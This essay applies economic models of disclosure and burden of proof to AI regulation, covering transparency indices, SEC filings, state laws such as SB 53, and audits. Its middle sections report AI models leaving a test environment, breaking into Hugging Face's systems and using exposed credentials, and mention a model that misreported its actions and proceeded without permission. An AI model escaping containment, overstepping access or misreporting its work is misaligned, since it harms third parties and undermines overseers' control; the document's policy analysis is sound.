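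These results assume that the senders choose at the same time. If they choose in sequence, a sender may hold back information she would like to reveal, because she fears what the others would reveal in reply.

### Hearing advocates on AI regulation

A legislator considering a law on AI will hear from AI companies, campaigners for stricter rules and researchers whom either side may fund. She can learn more from their disagreement about some claims than about others. If one side misdescribes the bill or leaves out a published study, the other can correct it, because both can read the same documents. But if a company describes tests that it ran in private, its critics have no evidence with which to challenge its account. She could then require the company to give its critics the results, or ask for them herself and treat a refusal as a bad sign.

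She should place the burden of proof on whoever would have had the evidence. That is usually the company if the question is how a model behaved in the company's own tests, but it may be the campaigners if the question is how they estimated a danger.

She also has to check whether the sources' interests conflict on each particular claim. A company has good reason to correct a competitor who exaggerates how much safer its model is. It has much less reason to correct the claim that such models in general are safe, just as neither dam company mentioned the dry river. Two groups that both want stricter rules have equally little reason to correct each other's exaggerations of the danger. If everyone at the hearing would benefit from the same mistake, she needs another witness whom that mistake would harm.

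Some sources are less independent than they look. Bownds (2021), in *How the insiders win*, describes a study by Bertrand and colleagues of comments on proposed US federal rules. Shortly after a firm gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the firm. Recent grantees' comments were also more similar to the firm's than other nonprofits' comments were. When grantees had commented, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the firm's comments. Firms may give to groups that already agree with them, so the pattern does not prove that the money changed anyone's opinion. Either way, a legislator who counts the firm and its grantees as independent sources will overestimate how much support a claim has.

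Inviting more witnesses helps most when they stand to lose by withholding evidence, for example because they have a legal duty to disclose it and risk a penalty. An engineer who could lose her job by testifying, or a company whose evidence would reveal trade secrets, faces a disclosure cost instead. Such witnesses may say less if they expect others to speak. Protecting them or taking their evidence in confidence may do more good than inviting more witnesses, although the results on disclosure costs show that slightly reducing these costs for everyone does not always help.

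A legislator can allow for unequal resources more easily if he or she knows about them. In the arbitration example, suppose the customer has only a 20 per cent chance of obtaining proof and the contractor has 80 per cent. An arbitrator who puts the burden of proof on the contractor is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, but one who puts it on the customer is wrong in 40 per cent. A well-funded side can also bury the other's evidence under a mass of irrelevant material. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model rules this out by assuming that the listener can process everything without effort.

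If neither side can afford to look for a piece of evidence, no burden of proof can produce it. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) found that the adversarial system achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial system. The inquisitorial system may still be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation, whereas in an adversarial system the parties' wealth limits it. By the same reasoning, a legislature that expects one side to be much poorer could pay for that side's research or commission research of its own.

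## AI companies: what publication and silence reveal

A legislator who asks how an AI company's models behaved in private tests usually has to rely on what the company publishes. This would not matter if the unraveling argument applied, because she could treat any gap as bad news. For the argument to work, outsiders must know that the company has a result and be able to check it once it is published. Publishing must be free, and the company must always gain when people think better of its model. Its audience must also think worse of the company when it leaves something out. None of these conditions fully holds for frontier AI developers, which build the most capable models, but some are closer to holding than others.

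### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It scores 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a company's flagship model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. A company gets a point for publishing a piece of information, whether the news is good or bad.

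The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven agreed, and the team gathered public information on six others, with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores, which raised the average by almost 10 points. The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

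The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are hard to compare because 55 of the indicators are new and only nine are unchanged. Other changes are stronger evidence that companies are disclosing less. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The December 2025 edition is the most recent, so there are no comparable figures for models released since.

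Companies were much more willing to publish tests of what their models can do than tests of what could go wrong.

| What the test measures | Companies that publish results | Companies that also publish the code and prompts needed to repeat the test |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 |
| Risks, with results published at release | 4 of 13 | 1 |
| How well safeguards work | 3 of 13 | 0 |

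Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results at release. Eight other companies published capability results but no risk results. Five companies listed their models' safeguards but published no test of whether those safeguards work. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help to sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits. The gap could also arise because companies run fewer risk tests than capability tests, and the index cannot distinguish between these explanations.

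### Can outsiders check the results?

Most published results fall between proof and cheap talk. Even with the code and prompts, outsiders would need to know whether the model had seen the test questions in training, which would inflate its score. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses the overlap between its training data and the test questions. But outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, so a company that greatly exaggerates its scores risks exposure.

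Outsiders cannot run that check on models that a company keeps for its own use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly rely on such models for their research. Outsiders can test these models only if the company gives them access. A member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. An inspection like this is better evidence than a company's own account, although the company decides whom to admit and what to show them.

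### Reading a missing result

Outsiders rarely have a full list of the tests a company ran, but they can often guess what was on it. Nine of the 13 companies publish the risks they considered, and seven publish the level at which they would consider a risk unacceptable, so a reader can look for the results that ought to exist for each. Earlier reports also suggest what a company is able to measure. AI21 Labs was evidently able to measure its computing power in 2024, so it probably knows the figure it did not disclose in 2025.

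Suppose a company describes a safeguard but publishes no test of how well it works. Assume a test result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The first two rows of the table below come from the threshold model for sellers who may have no result to disclose. The other rows add a disclosure cost, measured on the same scale as the result.

| Chance that the company ran the test | Cost of publishing | Result to expect after silence | Chance that a silent company is withholding a result | Best result it would withhold |
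|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.24 | 68% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 76% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.35 | 85% | 0.65 |

If a silent company probably ran the test and could publish the result for free, the reader should expect a poor safeguard. If it may well not have run the test, she should lower her estimate only a little, from 0.5 to 0.41. A modest disclosure cost keeps more companies silent, but most of them still have poor results, so the result she should expect hardly changes. She can expect a silent company's safeguard to be decent only if the cost is large, and even then she should expect it to be worse than average.

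The model assumes that a company lacks test results only by chance, but real companies decide which tests to run. A company that expects a bad result can skip the test, so an untested safeguard deserves less trust than the first row suggests. Published results also deserve somewhat less trust if the company may have picked the best of many.

A well-known case of silence is Bing Chat, an AI assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. It sometimes threatened its users, who posted the conversations online. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind them. They argue that such a report would have helped researchers but was not in Microsoft's public relations interest. Microsoft almost certainly knew more about the causes than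 outsiders did, so its silence was a choice. The reason for that choice is unclear, because a full account might have embarrassed the company or might have shown rivals how it trained the model.

Some politicians and researchers want strong evidence of harm before they regulate AI, but Casper and colleagues argue that companies hold much of that evidence and publish it selectively. A legislator who waits for published proof will therefore underestimate the risks, unless she allows for what is missing, as the sceptical buyer does. Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that bring evidence to light.

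### The case for withholding

Some of the reasons companies give for secrecy are good, because secrecy can protect the public as well as the company. If a developer describes its safeguards in detail, people who want to misuse the model can learn how to get around them. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could use the same information.

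Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. The share of computing power that a company gives to each project may reveal its research strategy or a new model long before release. If rivals learn that a company has shifted computing power towards automated AI research, they could do the same, which might make everyone less safe. Frequent testing of internal models takes expensive equipment and staff time.

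Legal risk is harder to judge. According to Wan and colleagues, copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and the 13 companies earned on average only 15 per cent of the points for describing the data's basic properties. A company that names its sources may be giving evidence to the people suing it. This risk is real, but it is greatest for companies with something to answer for, so the most damaging information stays hidden.

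Charnock and colleagues also mention that a company might attract scrutiny by admitting that its models work with little human oversight. In the threshold model, this scrutiny is not a disclosure cost, because it is how the public and regulators respond to learning something unfavourable. The wish to avoid that response is what makes silence suspicious.

To address most of the other drawbacks of disclosure, Charnock and colleagues propose disclosing less, later or to fewer people. A company can publish a summary, wait until the information is no longer sensitive, or give the details to regulators and auditors in confidence. Anthropic, for example, let METR see internal documents when it assessed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. With a summary, the company again chooses what outsiders see. Confidential access avoids this if the auditor can ask for whatever she wants,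 but the public then has to trust the auditor.

These options make silence easier to interpret. A company that refuses to publish a result may be protecting a secret worth 0.3 on the scale above. If it also refuses to show the result to an auditor bound to confidentiality, secrecy becomes a much weaker explanation, and the reader's interpretation should move back towards the row with no cost.

Comparing companies also helps, provided they have similar amounts to lose by disclosing. IBM scored every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, which it says cost about $10 million to build. This shows that full disclosure is possible, but IBM had less to protect than developers of much larger models. Wan and colleagues note that companies were most secretive about computing power for the models that probably used the most. OpenAI and Anthropic are a closer match. They differed on 15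 indicators, with Anthropic disclosing enough on 13 and OpenAI on the other two. The need to protect secrets is unlikely to explain all 15 differences on its own.

### Audiences that want different news

Unlike the seller in the running example, an AI company has several audiences, and they may react to the same result in opposite ways. A high score on a test of hacking ability suggests to investors that the model is powerful and to regulators that it is dangerous.

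In an invented example, a company's score on such a test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Investors value the company at the score they expect. Regulators impose restrictions that cost the company 0.5 if they expect a score above 0.7. A company that publishes a score of 0.8 therefore ends up with 0.3. In one equilibrium, companies stay silent if their scores are below 0.4 or between 0.7 and 0.9. The average score in this silent group is 0.4, so investors value each silent company at 0.4, regulators don't restrict it, and it would not gain by publishing.

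A regulator who took silence to mean a weak model would be wrong about a third of these companies. If everyone reads silence as a score of 0, full disclosure is also an equilibrium, but investors and regulators may not settle on that reading.

Audiences also differ in how much they use what companies publish. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and so asks about training data and safeguards. Consumers can do less with this information. The groups are small, and Amazon scored well below the other three business suppliers, so customer type can explain only part of the difference.

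Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, finished next to one another in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a high one. If so, unraveling stops before full disclosure, because these companies have little reason to reveal more, like a seller whose vague claim already secures the sale.

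### Who penalises silence?

Investors have more legal power to punish omissions than most other audiences. Publicly traded American companies must report certain important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. For *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from 1,741 companies, made between November 2022 and September 2025.

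The researchers used an AI model to classify the filings that contained enough text. It rated two-thirds of them positive (4,952), 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Almost all were about business matters such as partnerships and financial results, and they rarely mentioned safety. Companies made most of their disclosures about AI's effects under a voluntary heading for miscellaneous events.

The share of good news does not prove that companies were hiding bad news. Many may have had mostly good news about AI in those years, and signing a major contract requires a filing, while discovering that a model is unsafe may not. The near-absence of safety matters is stronger evidence, but the data cover few frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were then private and did not have to file, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google each made at most 14 filings. Strauss and colleagues want a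 dedicated heading for AI incidents, modelled on the one regulators introduced for cyberattacks in 2023.

Annual reports contain far more about risk. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains that the law requires companies to describe their most significant risks in these reports, and that false or incomplete reports can lead to fines, lawsuits or criminal charges. An Autonomy Institute study, described in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings*, found that 380 companies in the S&P 500 share index added or expanded a description of AI as a material risk in 2025.

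A penalty for omissions therefore seems to make companies mention risks, but it does not make them describe those risks specifically. Strauss and colleagues found the descriptions superficial and full of stock phrases. When three-quarters of large companies give similar warnings, an investor learns little about any one company from its warning. Grossman expected something like this in 1981, when he argued that companies afraid of lawsuits would bury the facts that matter.

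Outside the stock market, a silent developer mainly risks criticism and a low ranking. Seven of the companies that Wan and colleagues approached, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part in the index. One of the seven said its team was too busy. Two other companies did not reply. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now require some reports from developers.

### Bad news that companies volunteered

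With weak penalties for silence, companies might seem unlikely to announce their own failures. OpenAI did so several times in 2026.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not yet know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. During an evaluation of their hacking abilities, the models had left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. OpenAI also disclosed that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. A week later, it added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services.

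The simplest explanation is that OpenAI expected the truth to come out. Suppose admitting a failure does a company damage D, and being caught hiding it adds further damage F. Silence then does less damage on average only if the chance of discovery is below D/(D + F). If being caught would double the damage, the company should confess once the chance of discovery exceeds one half, and if it would triple the damage, once the chance exceeds one third.

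By 21 July that chance was probably high. Hugging Face had already reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026), and some OpenAI employees knew what had happened. The timing also suggests that OpenAI was in no great hurry to tell Hugging Face. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) cites a report of a ten-day delay, although OpenAI may have spent some of that time establishing the facts.

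OpenAI may also have seen an advantage in disclosing the incident. Its statement called the incident "unprecedented", stressed the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to them. The same statement might worry regulators and attract customers. Commentators disagreed about how to interpret it, and Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reports calls for more transparency.

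This motive does not explain what OpenAI published next. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company reported in August that it had seen warning signs in late May and let the evaluation continue. The admission reflects badly on its management and does not advertise its models. OpenAI's July statement had not mentioned these signs. The company had called its findings preliminary and may not yet have connected the signs to the breach, but an outsider cannot tell this from concealment.

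By then OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved. A company that cared only about avoiding discovery would be unlikely to invite investigators, who might uncover more bad news. OpenAI may have wanted a reputation for candour, been sincerely worried, or faced so much suspicion that refusing an investigation would have looked worse. How much the invitation reveals about OpenAI's motives depends largely on how freely the investigators could work. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the incident.

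In September OpenAI published a wider review of its models' behaviour in training and testing. It had notified "dozens of third parties" that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services. Some of those parties might never have traced the problem to OpenAI, so sincere concern or reputation explains the notices better than fear of discovery does. In *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*, Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the company, accuses it of dragging its feet and points out that it did not say how many incidents there had been.

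OpenAI did not volunteer everything. Four days later the *New York Times*, drawing on messages it had seen, reported that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible.

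On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article based partly on an interview with the company's head of safety systems. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking permission.

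Fear of discovery is a weaker explanation here, because outsiders could not test a model that OpenAI had not released. An employee might have leaked the story, but the company could also have dropped the model quietly. Concern about safety may explain why OpenAI cancelled the release, but reputation better explains why it told a newspaper. The announcement came three days after the review of OpenAI's models' behaviour, and it suggested that the company's safety standards could stop a product. Cancelling a release means losing sales, so it is better evidence of those standards than a promise. Announcements of this kind cannot show how often companies find similar faults and release the model anyway.

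## Disclosure laws and their effects on testing and risk-taking

When a company announces one of its failures, outsiders still have to guess how many others it did not disclose. Several American states now require AI developers to publish some of what they know. In the threshold models, such a mandate acts as a very large penalty for concealment. In the running example, a penalty above 0.5 makes every informed seller disclose, so only uninformed sellers stay silent.

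The deterrent to a seller is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 5, five times the price of a perfect item.

Researchers used data from a laboratory game to simulate a disclosure mandate, and receivers' guesses improved only slightly. But the senders in that game had their evidence from the start. In a real market, a disclosure law can also change which tests a seller runs and which risks he takes.

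### The incentive not to test

Suppose the seller learns his item's quality only if he pays 0.05 for a test. The test gives him proof of the exact quality, and the buyer cannot see whether he has run it.

Without a law, a buyer who believed that a silent seller had not tested would pay 0.5 for his item. He could then test in secret, show any result above 0.5 and hide the rest. Half the time he would get 0.75 on average, and otherwise 0.5, so his expected price would be 0.625, or 0.575 after paying for the test. This is more than the 0.5 he would get without testing, so he tests, and a buyer who understands this does not believe him when he claims to know nothing. If she pays less for silence, he has even more reason to test. In the only equilibrium, he always tests, and unraveling makes him reveal whatever he finds.

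Now suppose a law requires the seller to publish any test result he has but does not require him to test. If he obeys it, his silence means he has not tested, so the buyer pays 0.5. If he tested, he would also receive 0.5 on average, but the test would cost 0.05, so he does not test.

| Rule | Does the seller test? | Buyer's average squared error | Seller's average income after testing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
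| No law | Yes | 0 | 0.45 |
| He must publish any result | No | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| He must test and publish | Yes | 0 | 0.45 |

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this argument in 1985. The seller in the example benefits from the law meant to restrain him, because the law makes his claim of ignorance believable.

The buyer loses 0.083 and the seller saves 0.05, so the law does more harm than good in this example. If the test cost 0.1, the seller would still run it without the law, so the law would prevent a test that cost more than the information was worth to the buyer. Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that sellers who may choose what to disclose can have too strong an incentive to acquire information. He also considered information that people can use. If the test reveals faults that the seller can repair, and the repairs raise average quality from 0.5 to 0.6, the seller will pay 0.05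 for the test even though he must publish the result.

AI developers run many tests to learn how to improve their models, and a rule requiring them to publish the results should not discourage those tests much. It is more likely to discourage tests that could lead to restrictions on a model without showing how to improve it. It may also discourage tests for dangers to people other than customers, since customers may not pay more for a model that is safer for others.

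### Hidden failures and risky projects

Being able to hide bad news also affects what people do before the outcome is known. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study an agent, such as a manager, who chooses a project in private. He may later receive proof of how it turned out, which he can show or hide. An observer, such as the stock market, then estimates the outcome, and the agent wants that estimate to be high.

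In their example, one project yields 4 for certain, and the other yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 3. The agent receives proof of the outcome 40 per cent of the time. If the observer expects him to choose the safe project, she takes silence to mean 4. He could then secretly choose the risky one, show a 6 and hide a 0, and her estimate would average 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5, or 4.4. Choosing the safe project is therefore not an equilibrium.

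The observer expects the agent to choose the risky project, so she estimates the outcome at 2.25 when he stays silent. Her estimates are right on average, so the agent averages 3. Switching secretly to the safe project would not help him, because he could prove the 4 only 40 per cent of the time and would average 2.95. He would be better off if she saw the outcome with a probability he could not influence, because he would then choose the project with the highest average.

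The agent in this example gets 75 per cent of what the best project would bring. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that he always gets at least 50 per cent, provided that no outcome is worth less than zero and there is some chance of proof. When he hides a failure, he receives the value the observer infers from his silence, so the option to hide adds at most that value to a project's appeal. That value cannot exceed the average outcome she expects, because he hides only the worse results. A project can therefore look at most twice as good as it is.

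He can lose almost half of the best possible payoff. Suppose a long shot pays 100 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing, and proof arrives 1 per cent of the time. The long shot is worth 1 on average, yet there is an equilibrium in which he chooses it over a certain 1.98. He is guaranteed a larger share if he also cares about the real outcome. When the real outcome accounts for a quarter of his payoff, he gets at least 75 per cent of the best.

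If only an opposition politician can reveal how a policy turned out, he will disclose failures and hide successes, so the incumbent becomes too cautious. If both politicians are equally likely to have proof, this caution cancels the incumbent's incentive to take too much risk, and he chooses the best policy.

A developer that can announce a breakthrough and keep quiet about a dangerous failure has the same reason to gamble as the manager. A rule that makes it publish both removes that reason, because it can no longer show only its successes. This holds even if the rule also leads the developer to run fewer tests, as long as the developer cares somewhat about the real outcome. A mandate may therefore lead to better-chosen projects that the public knows less about. However, the 50 per cent bound offers little reassurance about AI accidents, because it covers only the agent's own loss and not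 harm to bystanders.

### What the laws compel

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA, requires each of these large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if it involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.

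The company decides which tests the framework contains, so the law requires only the testing that the company has promised. Two other duties also depend on how much the company investigates. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, so it has nothing to send if it made no assessment. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report.

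SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions where they can and keep the original for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the public gets an anonymised yearly summary from 2027.

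The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large category. Suppose a company would lose $10 million in business by admitting a bad result, and $11 million, including the maximum fine, if it hid the result and was exposed. Hiding the result would still cost less on average unless the chance of exposure was above 91 per cent. Damage to the company's reputation could change that calculation. The law's protection for safety staff who report violations could also change it, because it makes exposure more likely, and it may well deter companies more than the fine does.

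New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes the same approach. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's financial regulator can also write further rules, a power that California's law does not broadly grant, and could use them to specify what a framework must contain.

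Illinois has gone further and will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, a year after most of its act takes effect, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators dropped the requirement. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for organisations that assess AI models and AB 1405 as a register of auditors with standards for their independence. The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls its framework voluntary.

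| Law | Testing | Publication | Truthfulness | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only what the company's framework promises | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Required | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Only what the company's framework promises | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Required | No audit, but a state office monitors compliance |
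| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Largely modelled on California and New York | Largely modelled on California and New York | Largely modelled on California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | Integrity standards for auditors | Voluntary assessments, and a register of auditors by 2029 |

Developers can follow a code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the European code. In it, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

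The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of California's SB 53. The state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the statute, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but not if it does so in a test designed to elicit deception. The public therefore learned about the break-in from announcements that SB 53 did not require. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

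### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to the complaint, as described in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's May 2026 framework commits it to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in four categories of risk. The categories are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

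OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy that it calls the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control.

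The wording of the newer framework partly supports both sides. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But it states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. If it did not, it may have broken its own framework, depending on how much discretion "where appropriate and practicable" allows.

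An outsider who trusted the mandate completely would conclude that OpenAI had made no loss-of-control assessment. She cannot be so sure, because the fine is only $1 million and the text is disputed. If she thought it 90 per cent likely that OpenAI had a result, and that publishing it would cost nothing, the threshold model would give a chance of about two in three that it was withholding bad news. That figure is probably too high, because OpenAI left out the tiers in every category, including cyber risk, where it published an unfavourable rating under its older policy. It seems more likely that OpenAI prefers its own scheme than that it is hiding selected results. The omission is most suspicious for loss of control, because the older policy has no substitute for that rating.

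OpenAI had defended itself on similar grounds before. In February the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own policy required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that the policy's wording was ambiguous. Fortune also reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

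These disputes show a weakness in a law that enforces each company's own promises. A company can be fined for breaking a precise promise, so it has reason to promise less and in vaguer terms. Readers can treat "where appropriate and practicable" as a promise of very little, just as the buyer takes "at least 0.4" to mean 0.4. Companies would then gain by being specific, but only if enough customers and regulators read frameworks this way.

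### Trust but verify

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to collect evidence for later laws. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report published in November 2026 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops the case. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California build up independent testing and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

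The report discloses that its writers have some interests of their own. By the time it was published, one had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of its advisory group had moved to OpenAI. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but a reader who wants a source with opposing interests would have to look elsewhere.

Several people consider California's AI safety law, SB 53, too weak. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, had proposed a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and he told Pho that settling for the narrower law was a mistake. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Even OpenAI has argued that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

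Audits address part of the problem. An auditor with access to a company's records can distinguish an untested model from one that tested badly, which a reader of published reports often cannot do. But a compliance audit measures the company against its own framework, so a company that promised little can pass easily. If a test was never run, the auditor has no result to report unless she can order the test or run it herself. In Illinois, the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, like the seller who picks his own laboratory. The independence standards in California's AB 1405 are an attempt to address this. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a federal plan proposed by OpenAI relied on testing methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

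Other critics object to the burden. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two audit laws because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. This objection is stronger for audits, where states may set different standards, than for publication, where New York amended its law to match California's. Both states allow their regulators to accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of state ones.

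The federal government has not passed such a law, and President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets.

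## AI systems as advisers whose aims are unknown

A disclosure law can make a company publish what it knows about its model, but most people learn about the model from its answers. Someone who asks an AI model which laptop to buy, or whether a contract is fair, is in the buyer's position. She may not know what the model's training has led it to favour, and its developer may not know either. When theorists write that a model "wants" something, they need not mean that it is conscious or has desires. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that it is enough for the model to behave as if it were reasoning strategically.

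### Cheap talk or commitment?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat advice from language models as cheap talk because the models cannot commit to a verified policy. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) treat the same systems as committed senders. The developer chooses a rule for continuing any conversation, which represents fixing a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and then releasing it. The user knows the rule and responds as best serves her.

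An AI assistant partly fits both Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a disclosure rule, and cheap talk, in which it does not. Suppose a shop's assistant labels some items "recommended". Each item costs 0.6, and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If customers know that the assistant recommends only items with a quality above 0.2, they expect recommended items to have an average quality of 0.6 and buy them. The assistant's weights fix this rule, so it will not recommend an item of quality 0.1. But the shop chose the weights. If customers cannot tell which rule it chose, the shop would sell more with a model that recommends everything, for as long as customers trusted the label. Customers who realise this will ignore the label, as they would ignore cheap talk, even though the assistant always follows its rule.

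Commitment helps a sender only if the receiver knows what the sender has committed to. An AI adviser with fixed weights is therefore a committed sender only if users can learn its reporting policy. Otherwise, its advice is close to cheap talk. To learn this policy, users can test the model on questions whose answers they know, or compare its past advice with what happened. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which reliable past behaviour, reputation and repeated dealings make cheap talk credible. But a developer may update the model, a business may add instructions that users never see, and some advice concerns questions whose answers nobody finds out.

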